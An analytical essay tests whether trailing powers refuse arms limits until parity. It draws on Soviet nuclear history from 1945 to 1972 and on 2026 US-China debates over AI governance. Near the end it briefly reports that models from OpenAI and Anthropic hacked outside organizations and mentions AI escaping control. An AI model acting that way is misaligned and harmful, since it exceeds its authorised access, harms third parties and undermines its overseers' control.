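# Do trailing powers refuse arms limits until they reach parity? The Soviet record and China's choices on AI

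## What the claim says, and how far behind Moscow was from 1945 to 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over nuclear weapons in 1946, when only the United States had any. In 1972 they signed their first agreements capping strategic forces, the weapons each side held for striking the other's homeland. These agreements are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. In the twenty-six years between, they exchanged many proposals and concluded few treaties, and for most of that time the Soviet Union had far fewer strategic weapons than the United States.

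Some analysts apply a lesson from that record to artificial intelligence. They say Moscow refused serious limits on strategic arms while it was behind, and negotiated only once it had caught up, in the late 1960s. They predict that China, which is behind the United States in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), will not accept limits on advanced AI until it has closed the gap. These claims are linked by the parity-first view, the general rule that a trailing state refuses such limits until it has caught up.

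The claim's history could be right and its prediction still unsupported, because Moscow may have acted as it did for reasons peculiar to the Soviet Union, or to bombs and missiles. The history also depends on why arms talks began, as well as when. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* gives the same order of events, with Soviet missile numbers approaching the American ones by the late 1960s and talks following. But it attributes the talks to American worry that the Soviet force would soon pull ahead, so by that account Washington changed its mind, not Moscow.

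### Terms

A trailing power is the state that is behind its rival in the capability under negotiation. A state can trail in one capability and lead in another. In 1948, for example, the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but its armed forces had about 2.9 million men to the American 1.7 million, according to figures that *The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972* (Gorton, 1980), a master's thesis in history, takes from earlier works. Parity means rough equality in a capability, as both sides judge it, and any claim of parity needs to specify the measure, such as missiles or warheads.

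Arms control is usually defined very broadly. Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, a study for the US Air Force Academy's research institute, follows Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in using the term for every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. That includes both capability limits and rules of conduct. A capability limit caps, cuts or freezes what a state may build or develop. A rule of conduct governs how a state tests, uses or reports a capability without limiting its size. SALT I contained a capability limit, a freeze on the number of long-range missiles. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space, was closer to a rule of conduct because both sides kept testing underground. According to the Foreign Policy Research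 Institute, 54 percent of all American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after the treaty.

An agreement locks in the gap when it freezes the present inequality, so that the trailing power is no longer allowed to catch up. Gorton reads the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under an international agency, in roughly this way. On that reading, the United States would have kept its nuclear supremacy until the agency was operational, while other countries would have come under control at once.

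A strategic launcher is a missile silo, submarine tube or bomber able to deliver a nuclear weapon to the other superpower. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above about 5,500 km. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is meant to shoot down incoming warheads. States can check compliance with a limit through on-site inspection or national technical means. On-site inspection sends inspectors into the other state's territory, as the Baruch Plan would have done. National technical means, which SALT I relied on, are satellites, radar and other sensors that monitor from outside.

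### The nuclear balance

The table follows *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, a 1990 working paper by Norris and Cochran, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The series is reasonable to rely on, since the National Academy of Sciences took the force data in *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) from a later edition. The warhead columns count only strategic warheads.

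| End of year | US ICBMs | US submarine missiles | US bombers | US warheads | Soviet ICBMs | Soviet submarine missiles | Soviet bombers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 9 | – | – | – | – |
| 1950 | 0 | 0 | 462 | 400 | – | – | – | – |
| 1956 | 0 | 0 | 1,470 | 2,123 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 84 |
| 1960 | 12 | 32 | 1,515 | 3,127 | 4 | 30 | 104 | 354 |
| 1962 | 203 | 144 | 1,306 | 3,451 | 30 | 72 | 133 | 481 |
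| 1966 | 1,004 | 560 | 575 | 5,040 | 333 | 78 | 159 | 954 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 656 | 399 | 4,986 | 1,053 | 221 | 157 | 1,815 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 656 | 457 | 7,873 | 1,547 | 503 | 157 | 2,573 |

The dashes mark years before 1956, when the Soviet columns begin. The Soviet Union had the bomb from 1949. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a series reposted by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists 5 Soviet warheads of all kinds in 1950 and 200 in 1955, compared with 369 and 3,057 American ones. Delivering them was harder. By 1953 the Soviet Union had about 1,000 Tu-4 bombers, copies of the American B-29, but Gorton explains that they could reach the United States only on one-way missions from bases in the far north. American bombers of the same design could fly from Europe.

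The date of Soviet parity depends on which weapons are counted. The two sides were level in ICBMs at the end of 1969, the year the strategic arms talks opened, with 1,053 Soviet missiles to 1,054 American. The Soviet Union then had about two thirds as many strategic launchers of all kinds as the United States (1,431 to 2,109), and it drew level around the end of 1971. (Norris and Cochran's printed totals for Soviet launchers from 1960 to 1972 are higher than the sums of their own columns, and the sums are the safer figures.) The United States led in strategic warheads throughout the series, which ends in 1989. Its lead widened again after 1970 because it began fitting its missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target, some years before the Soviet Union did. So the claim that Moscow negotiated once it had caught up is true for ICBMs but not for warheads.

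All of these numbers are less certain than they look. Norris and Cochran relied mostly on US government documents for both sides, because Moscow published almost nothing about its forces, and American agencies disagreed with one another. The American warhead figures depend heavily on assumptions about how many bombs each aircraft carried. Bomber weapons account for 3,104 of the 3,451 warheads listed for 1962. The revised edition, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran 1997), raises the Soviet bomber count for 1956 from 22 to 40. It also notes that the Americans had modified only 23 B-29s to carry atomic bombs by the end of 1946, so the 125 bombers in the first row were a much weaker force than their number suggests.

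Beliefs at the time were sometimes further off. The United States was ahead in the 1950s, but many Americans feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In Gorton's account, the forces that the United States built in response to those fears made its lead much larger. Later American estimates were better. The Pentagon's annual reports listed 4,200 strategic warheads for the United States and 1,350 for the Soviet Union in September 1969. Both figures are well below the table's, but the ratio is about three to one in both sources. Norris and Cochran think the published numbers were low partly because true bomber loads would have revealed too much about American war plans.

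Other counts differ more. An undated fact sheet, *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, which cites the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff and the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, lists 44 Soviet ICBMs for that year, where the table has 30. It also lists about 300 Soviet warheads against more than 6,000 American ones, a ratio of twenty to one, compared with seven to one in the table. Totals that include battlefield and stored weapons are larger still. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) gives the declassified American peak as 31,255 warheads in 1967, nearly six times the strategic figure for that year. I know of no count that puts the Soviet Union close to the United States in 1962.

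### What a fair test needs

A Soviet refusal supports the parity-first view only if the United States made a serious offer, Moscow was behind and knew it, Moscow answered the offer, and there is evidence of its reasons.

An offer is serious if the leading power would have carried it out once accepted, and if it requires something of that power too. It need not be generous. But if the terms would keep the trailing power behind, a refusal doesn't show whether that power was determined to reach parity first or was ready to sign a more even-handed agreement.

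Soviet leaders knew the size of their own forces, but Washington did not. During the missile-gap years, the United States believed it was falling behind when it was actually ahead. These differences in knowledge bear on Washington's offers as well as Moscow's answers, since a government that believes it is falling behind will not bargain like one that knows it is ahead.

Governments often respond to arms-limit proposals without a clear yes or no. They make counter-proposals, abstain, or let talks run on, and each of these can be a refusal or an opening bid. Timing alone is weak evidence of their reasons, because much besides the missile count changed in the late 1960s, and public statements can mislead. Stalin said in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. In private, as Gorton recounts, he told the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas that the bomb was a powerful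 thing, and he had already ordered his own programme to hurry.

If a trailing power accepted even one capability limit while far behind, that would weaken the parity-first view more than another refusal would strengthen it. Accepting a rule of conduct would weaken the view less, because the view is about capability limits.

The main difficulty in testing the claim is establishing whether the leader made a fair offer. If it never did, the trailing power had no chance to refuse one, and its refusals of other proposals do not show how it would have responded. This difficulty arises in the Soviet case. Wheeler regards the American effort of 1946 as a good-faith attempt at control, but finds that by early 1947 the Truman administration had quietly decided to keep negotiating for the sake of public diplomacy, without expecting results. NSC 68, the administration's strategy paper of April 1950,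 came close to making this approach a doctrine. It ruled out an effective agreement until there was concrete evidence of a decisive change in Soviet policy, and it treated a sound negotiating position as a weapon in the ideological conflict.

That is not enough reason to dismiss every American proposal after 1947, because NSC 68 also held that the United States must be ready to live with any agreement the Soviets accepted, which limited what its diplomats could propose. Still, a Soviet refusal from around 1950 is weak evidence about trailing powers, because the United States had little desire or expectation that Moscow would accept. Even the evidence from 1946 is open to dispute. Gorton calls the Baruch Plan a way for Washington to have its cake and eat it, since a Soviet refusal would put the blame on Moscow. Two months before the plan was presented, the American ambassador in Moscow had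 warned that the Russians had no interest in a workable system of control.

### Timeline of decisions

- June 1946: The United States presents the Baruch Plan at the United Nations on the 14th; Andrei Gromyko replies for Moscow on the 19th with a proposal to ban the bomb.
- December 1946: The UN Atomic Energy Commission approves the American plan by ten votes to none; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain.
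- 1948 to 1962: Moscow puts forward a series of disarmament proposals, including a separate ban on nuclear tests in 1955.
- 1957 to 1961: Nikita Khrushchev claims more missile strength than the Soviet Union has.
- 1963: The Soviet Union signs the Limited Test Ban Treaty with the United States and Britain.
- 1966: The Soviet Communist Party holds its 23rd Congress, to which Gorton dates the drive for strategic parity.
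- 1968: Moscow agrees to strategic arms talks; the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delays them.
- November 1969: The talks open.
- 1972: The two governments sign SALT I, made up of the ABM Treaty, which allows each side two missile-defence sites, and an Interim Agreement freezing ICBMs and submarine missiles.

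## The case that a trailing power waits for parity

Morriss (1990) gives one of the plainest statements of the parity-first view in *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899 - 1987*, a master's thesis in government at the College of William and Mary. He argues that a "clear parity of military capabilities" with the states that threatened it was the necessary condition for Moscow to negotiate seriously and sign meaningful agreements. When Moscow was behind, he expects it to have kept arming while it talked. A Soviet refusal at parity would not contradict his argument, because parity could be necessary without being enough. He thinks the strongest push towards an actual agreement was the need to move scarce resources from the armed forces to the civilian economy.

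Morriss covers the years from the first Hague peace conference to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and divides them by leader: Nicholas II and Lenin, then Stalin, Khrushchev and Brezhnev, and then the years from the second SALT treaty of 1979 to Gorbachev. For each period he recounts the proposals and treaties and tests six explanations for them: relative military strength, economic need at home, the prestige leaders had staked on success, propaganda value, fear of nuclear war (from 1945) and the threat from China (from the split of 1959). He sorts each leadership's attitude into one of four classes: staying out of talks, talking without meaning to agree, talking in earnest, and concluding agreements.

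He calls his conclusions suggestive rather than predictive, which seems right. He mostly leaves out American policy, so he can't tell whether a refusal came from weakness or from a bad offer. He also defines parity loosely, as equality that can be regional or strategic, nuclear or conventional, in numbers or in quality. With so many measures, an analyst who already knows a treaty's date can usually find a measure on which the two sides were equal.

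Some of the best evidence against Morriss is in his own early chapters. Nicholas II called the first Hague conference because Russia could not keep up with Austrian artillery and German rearmament. Morriss likewise attributes Soviet disarmament policy before 1934 to military inferiority, and he thinks Moscow pursued limits seriously between 1928 and 1934. In 1931 it agreed with Turkey to hold their Black Sea fleets at existing levels. In 1937 it signed a naval treaty with Britain, a much stronger sea power, that included a six-year pause in building cruisers. Both agreements limited capabilities, and Moscow felt weak when it signed them, though the 1937 treaty restrained it very little in practice because an escape clause let it respond to Japan's naval construction.

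Pilat (1988) makes a narrower claim in *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper. He argues that nuclear inferiority was the main reason for the Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan and to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to put some atomic material under an international agency for civilian use. In his view, Moscow could not accept American initiatives that would have perpetuated its inferiority and left it a regional power. He considers the treaties it signed between 1959 and 1968 on Antarctica, nuclear tests, outer space and the spread of nuclear weapons peripheral to the strategic relationship. In his account, Moscow first wanted limits on the central weapons in SALT, when parity was "in sight if not yet in place". The qualification matters because a state that expects to reach parity by the time it signs loses little by starting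 talks early.

Pilat also qualifies what he calls the received wisdom, that the pursuit of parity ruled out serious negotiation. He grants it some validity but thinks it more accurate to say that Moscow wanted to end first the American monopoly and then American superiority. The received view implies that Moscow should have been content once the two sides were equal, while Pilat's implies that it would sign limits that held the United States back and keep building wherever those limits left room. He thinks SALT gave Moscow that opportunity, and by 1988 he doubted that Moscow was still satisfied with parity.

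Two weeks before the SALT talks opened in November 1969, the Time article *Arms Control* paraphrased the view of Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States. He believed that no significant strategic gap remained and that this would make it easier for both countries to act on their wish to limit the arms race. American officials who favoured arms control had a similar theory that Moscow had been building towards parity so that it would not have to negotiate from weakness.

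Arbatov's remark is good evidence that someone close to Soviet policy connected parity with limits. But a Soviet spokesman had a strong incentive to claim equality just before negotiations, and "easier" does not imply that limits were impossible before. Time itself noted that the United States was still far ahead in missile submarines and bombers.

### Four reasons to wait

**A freeze preserves the existing gap**, even though it applies the same rule to both sides. Equal percentage cuts also leave the sides unequal, since a force four times the size of its rival is still four times the size after both shrink by a quarter. Morriss sees this concern behind Soviet conduct at the United Nations in the late 1940s, when Moscow had no interest in an agreement that would preserve its inferiority while only the Americans had the bomb. Western governments reasoned similarly about armies in 1949, when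 they rejected a Soviet proposal to cut all forces by a third because they believed Soviet forces in Europe were much larger than their own.

**A weak party has little to trade.** In an arms agreement, each side gives up something the other wants gone, and a state with thirty missiles can't offer much in return for hundreds. Morriss thinks Moscow grew more confident of negotiating on favourable terms once it had ICBMs. But a follower can also trade away missiles it has not built yet, which weakens this argument. If it is building fast, the leader may concede a lot to stop it. The follower's best time to bargain could then be well before parity, while it still has growth to give up.

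**Inspection would expose the weakness.** If a state is weaker than its rival believes, the rival's mistake protects it, and inspectors would correct the mistake. They would also learn where its missiles are, which is more dangerous for a state with thirty missiles than for one with a thousand, because an attacker could hope to destroy all thirty at once. This is an argument about incentives, and the Soviet record supports it only loosely. Pilat reports that Moscow rejected the inspection in the Baruch Plan, but that does not show why it did so, and the Soviet objection that Morriss records was about national sovereignty. The argument also applies more to on-site inspection than to limits themselves, because the follower has much less to hide once the leader can count its missiles from satellites.

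**A state that is catching up has a reason to delay an agreement.** If the balance will be better for it next year, the terms will be too. Morriss applies this to the mid-1950s, when Soviet missile development looked so promising that even a limited agreement might have restricted Moscow too early. He also thinks the talks of the late 1940s helped Moscow stall until it had its own bomb. A trailing power may therefore negotiate for years without intending to sign, so its participation in talks is poor evidence against the view that trailing powers wait for parity.

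### What waiting is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that the leader has 1,000 launchers and has stopped building. The follower has 250 and adds 250 a year.

| Years from now | Leader | Follower | Ratio that a freeze would fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 250 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 750 | 4 to 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |

A trailing power that accepts a freeze today gives up the equality it could have had in three years. The Soviet ICBM buildup is close to this example. By Norris and Cochran's figures, the United States added 50 ICBMs between the end of 1966 and the end of 1969, while the Soviet Union added 720, or 240 a year. The freeze that the United States proposed in 1964 would have prevented most of that growth.

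The case for waiting depends heavily on the leader not building more. The number of years to parity is the present gap divided by the difference between the two building rates. A follower that is 750 launchers behind and adds 250 a year reaches parity in three years if the leader builds nothing, five if the leader adds 100 a year, and fifteen if the leader adds 200. If the leader adds 250 or more, the follower never catches up. If the leader adds 500 a year, then after three years it has 2,500 launchers to the follower's 1,000. The ratio has fallen from 4:1 to 2.5:1, but the gap has doubled from 750 launchers to 1,500, so whether the follower gained by waiting depends on whether it cares about the ratio or the gap.

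The follower also can't assume the leader's building rate will stay the same. A leader that stopped at 1,000 because it felt safe may start again when it sees the follower at 750. The United States enlarged its lead in this way when it feared a missile gap that did not exist.

Waiting can also fail if the follower runs out of money. In the example, parity requires 750 more launchers. If the follower can afford only 250, it reaches 2 to 1 and stops, and a leader that knows this has no reason to offer anything better. A poor state may even want limits to save money. In 1922, as Morriss recounts, the Soviet government proposed that it and its western neighbours each cut their forces by a quarter. The neighbours declined, and the Red Army shrank by a quarter the following year anyway. Moscow had already planned the reduction, and a treaty would have made its neighbours cut their forces too.

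This creates a tension in Morriss's theory. He considers economic pressure the strongest motive for serious negotiation, but a trailing power is likely to feel that pressure most while it is still paying to catch up.

### The carry-over to AI

*Before parity*, an essay of April 2026, argues that if nuclear history is a guide, with China in the Soviet role, "a credible conversation on governance and control will not be possible" until China has comparable capabilities. The occasion was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software, and a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi planned for the following month. The essay is credited only to the newsletter that published it, China Books Review, which appears to be separate from the Asia Society magazine of the same name.

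The essay makes the analogy in one sentence, without citing a Soviet decision or specifying what would make capabilities comparable. Of the four reasons to wait, the one about time fits the essay's account best, since it quotes an estimate by Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers could replicate Mythos within six to twelve months. A state that expects to catch up that soon has little reason to accept a freeze now. But American companies are still building, so China could match Mythos and still be behind. The essay also predicts that Washington will tighten chip export controls to delay China.

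Another of its reasons for doubting early talks is that Chinese espionage and the advance placement of cyberweapons in foreign networks create a high barrier to trust. That barrier doesn't depend on who is ahead, so it would remain at parity.

In the meantime China Books Review recommends five limited steps for the summit:

- The United States restates its red lines against Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure and commits itself to the same restraint.
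- When a new model crosses a defined capability threshold, the two countries observe a period in which defenders can catch up.
- China promises the same restraint if one of its own models overtakes the American ones.
- Deeper engagement depends on measurable changes in China's conduct in cyberspace.
- Both governments declare a shared interest in keeping the most dangerous AI from non-state actors, partly through safeguards in hardware.

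It would also extend the US-Chinese understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI accelerates. And in exchange for Chinese restraint, Washington could let Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to test the code of selected Chinese firms, with a cap on use.

These steps are mostly rules of conduct and conditions for further talks, and none of them caps model size or compute. The catch-up period comes closest to a capability limit, because it could delay the use of a new model, and it would bind the United States first.

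### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the parity-first view is that a trailing power will not make any agreement with the leader until it has caught up. The weak form applies this only to agreements that limit capabilities. Pilat and China Books Review hold something like the weak form. Morriss comes close to the strong form in his abstract, where he calls parity the necessary condition for agreements to be signed, but in his introduction he restricts the claim to "meaningful" agreements.

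A single agreement that a state signed freely, knowing it was behind, would refute the strong form of this view. The 1963 test ban and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty both meet that test. Defenders of the strong form can keep it only by dismissing every early agreement as peripheral. That may be fair for the Antarctic Treaty. But if they call an agreement peripheral only because it came before parity, no agreement could count against their view.

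The weak form is harder to refute. A counterexample would need a trailing power that knowingly accepted a cap, freeze or cut on the capability in which it trailed, with the limit taking effect before it caught up. Anyone testing the claim has to choose a measure of parity before looking at the dates. The Anglo-Soviet naval treaty of 1937 is a possible counterexample, but its escape clause makes it a weak one.

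The most informative offer would be an equal ceiling set above the follower's present force. In the invented example, that could be a cap of 1,000 launchers each, offered while the follower has 250. If the follower accepted, the weak form would be false as worded, and its defenders could then claim only that trailing powers refuse unequal limits. If it refused, fear of locking in the gap could not be the reason, since the ceiling would allow it to catch up. It might want to avoid inspection, get better terms or overtake the leader.

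## Three rival views: fear of falling behind, slowing the leader, and acceptable terms

The parity-first view is that a trailing power refuses arms limits because of how far behind it is. Three rival views are that it fears falling further behind, that it wants to slow the leader, or that it finds the terms on offer unacceptable. Some Americans defended each of these rival views in 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, September and November and their officials began to discuss AI.

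### The pressure view

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (McGuire, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the pressure view. Chris McGuire is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He led US policy towards China on AI at President Biden's National Security Council, and before that was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

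McGuire agrees with parity-first analysts that China will refuse meaningful constraints on AI for now. He estimates that it is about eight months behind and thinks it will keep refusing as long as it believes it can close that gap. Parity-first analysts expect China to accept limits once it has caught up, but McGuire expects it to do so once it has given up hope of catching up and fears American reprisal if it cheats. If both views are right, a trailing power is least willing to accept limits when it is close behind and gaining.

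McGuire's evidence includes the official US-China AI dialogue of 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to describe the gravest shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. He also reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. These strategists think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

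He sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude:

- Washington could loosen its export controls and let China catch up, then hope that China kept any agreement and did not turn its new capabilities against the United States.
- Washington could apply "maximum pressure", closing the loopholes in the controls to widen the gap while it kept up a narrow dialogue on safety.
- Washington could leave its policy alone and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to make Beijing put shared safety ahead of its own AI development.

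The parity-first view implies that an early agreement requires letting China catch up. McGuire rejects this because American security would then depend on Chinese goodwill. He also rejects waiting for a crisis, because the crisis might be a catastrophe.

The remaining option is pressure, which McGuire expects to work through fear. If Beijing saw a wide and rapidly growing gap, and thought American models threatened its security, it would find even modest limits on the United States worth negotiating for. China would have little leverage over the terms, but McGuire thinks it would be much more likely to comply, because the United States could use its better models to detect and punish cheating.

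He believes tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. China makes up some of the difference by buying American chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them through other countries and making its own with American tools.

The longer lead would matter a great deal if AI capability doubles every four months, as McGuire says. A model eight months behind the leader's would be two doublings behind, or a quarter as capable. At eighteen months it would be about one twenty-third as capable, and at twenty-four months one sixty-fourth. McGuire doesn't specify a unit of capability, so these ratios illustrate how a delay compounds, but we can infer little from them about what a given model could do.

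The main objection is that the controls have been in place since October 2022 without producing such a lead. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast from the same think tank, Mallaby (2026) told McGuire that Chinese models were still only three to six months behind. He also thought the controls treated China as the enemy, so Washington could hardly recruit Beijing to help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

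McGuire answered that managing the technology jointly with China would be much riskier than holding a clear lead, and that Beijing would not have cooperated in good faith anyway. As for the small gap, he said the controls constrain China more as each generation of models needs more chips. He estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would at best reach about 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, measured in computing power. Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's, and under the company's own plans that gap would grow to seventeen times in two years.

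So far the gap in models has not followed the gap in chips. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, McGuire told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that China was still six to eight months behind. He attributed this partly to banned chips and partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. This is a reasonable argument for closing the loopholes, but his estimate of an eighteen-month lead remains untested because Washington has never had controls without those loopholes.

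Pressure may also lead the follower to build what it can no longer buy. WiredGov's April expert comment, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. In November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in third countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expected Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind.

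A wide lead could also leave the United States with no reason to bargain. McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate to get limits on American AI, but if the United States were two years ahead, it would have less to fear from China and might not agree to any limits. His remarks to Froman suggest a reply. He said that while China is close, American rules that would let it narrow the gap are very hard to pass and may be unwise, but a bigger lead would give Washington time to regulate.

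Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) offers some support for that. It reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and a president who felt safer might be less reluctant. The Cold War precedent is discouraging, though, because the United States was far ahead in 1950, when NSC 68 ruled out an effective agreement for the time being.

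McGuire's reading of history supports waiting for a crisis better than it supports pressure. He says that US-Russian nuclear negotiations achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the hotline agreement and the test ban followed within nine months. But the United States had been far ahead all that time, so if a wide lead were enough, some agreement should have come sooner. McGuire could reply that in the 1950s Moscow still expected to catch up. Moscow's 1968 decision to enter strategic arms talks, made within days of a US Senate vote to fund missile defence, is the Soviet decision that best fits his view.

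### The slow-the-leader view

Other American hawks think China wants AI agreements now. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that Beijing has a "strong preference" for international AI arms control. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own companies did not. They also say that China is behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products rest, and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

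Only the second reason depends on a state being behind. Whether ahead or behind, a government that could cheat safely would like treaties that bound its rival. The argument from cheating also depends on poor verification. Dodge and Hochberg think verifying AI limits is close to impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no change in what the state owns when it switched from one to the other.

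The article's main example of Chinese eagerness is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. It presents the organization as a chance for a fast follower to gain technology and slow the leader through regulation. According to a note in the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part that contains this example and the case against verification, and the human authors edited it. Claude's role doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check the claims against other sources.

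Dodge and Hochberg recommend that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, and negotiate nothing. McGuire's policy is similar but includes dialogue, and the two analyses contradict each other about what China wants. McGuire says Beijing is extremely sceptical of arms control but has long sought an AI dialogue, which he thinks it values as a route to American technology. Both could be true if Beijing likes talks and international organizations but dislikes caps. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence shows only that it likes the talks and organizations.

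The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before the May summit, advises Washington to talk but sign nothing. It focuses less on why China might sign than on what would happen afterwards, citing two precedents. Japan left the Washington naval treaty system in 1934 and built freely, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and immediately began a huge secret weapons programme.

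R Street attributes both failures to the fact that compliance was hard to verify and defection carried little penalty. That explanation fits the biological case well but not the naval one, because Japan withdrew openly and battleships are easy to count. A state that dislikes a limit may eventually leave, as Japan did, and better inspection would not prevent that. R Street sees no equivalent of naval tonnage in AI, so it would confine the talks to shared concerns, crisis channels and common ground on military AI. It opposes binding commitments and even verifiable metrics.

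The Soviet evidence for the slow-the-leader view is the disarmament proposals Moscow made between 1948 and 1962. The Chinese evidence is harder to interpret. The view predicts that a government whose main aim is to slow the leader would eagerly welcome a slowdown, so a Chinese refusal should count against it. Something like that refusal happened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI backed him.

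According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticized AI executives' calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, and the state-owned China Daily called the proposal a coordinated effort to preserve American dominance. Chinese experts quoted in Qi's (2026) *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* thought that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. In December, Kanchwala's (2026) *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that Chinese AI experts had again rejected the idea.

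Defenders of the view can reply, with good reason, that Beijing turned down a package that would have held China back, so its refusal is weak evidence of how it would answer a limit that fell mainly on the United States. Amodei also wanted tighter curbs on Chinese model makers, so that the United States would keep its lead. The appeal came from company heads, and no American official had offered it to China. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Trump dismissed the safety worries as a "hoax".

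Still, Beijing could have welcomed the slowdown and attacked only the curbs, and its choice not to is mild evidence against the view. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that China will join an AI regime only so far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage. This claim avoids the difficulty but predicts much less, because they can explain either a signature or a refusal by whether China's leaders expected an advantage. The view is testable only if it predicts that a trailing power will seek limits that apply to both sides.

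### The terms view

Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, start from the dangers that both countries face. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that people could misuse a powerful model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whichever country built it, and that neither government can contain this danger alone. He thinks that the 2024 talks failed because the two sides came to discuss different things, and that China has since begun to take the gravest risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's.

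Singer wants a narrow conversation about how to test models for such dangers. He rejects any trade of chips for safety promises and thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He would also limit what each side reveals, because a detailed account of how to test a model for biological risks could help someone create them.

His colleague Sheehan (2026) is more modest about agreements, and in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* he says that binding ones with real force are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons and the two exchange information about threats and testing. He would decide what to share by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. For example, a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent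 more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Talks would also give each side some idea of how seriously the other takes a risk, so neither would have to assume the other was reckless.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further towards capability limits. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use talks planned for September to discuss slowing AI development. It proposed five results:

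- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a working group on pacing
- a joint declaration that both sides would publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The paper attributes a selfish motive to Beijing, since an AI system that escaped control and caused chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It suggests that Beijing is probably confident it can control Chinese companies and worries more that an American company will rush out a dangerous model. That worry became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked outside organizations. These incidents may be a mild version of the shock that McGuire would rather not wait for.

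This motive is hard to tell apart from the one Dodge and Hochberg describe. A China that feared an American accident and a China that wanted to overtake the United States would both ask for limits on American companies. The difference should appear when Washington asks China to accept the same limits and checks, because only a China that feared an accident would have reason to agree.

The Center for American Progress is also hopeful about some of China's conditions. A post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as a signal before the September talks, asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also asked Washington to show that any rules applied equally to American companies. The think tank considers this second condition mostly met, since the US government had already held back some American models while exempting Chinese open-weight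 ones, whose weights anyone can download. That seems too generous, because CCTV asked for public rules and outside audits, and the think tank itself describes the American system as secret.

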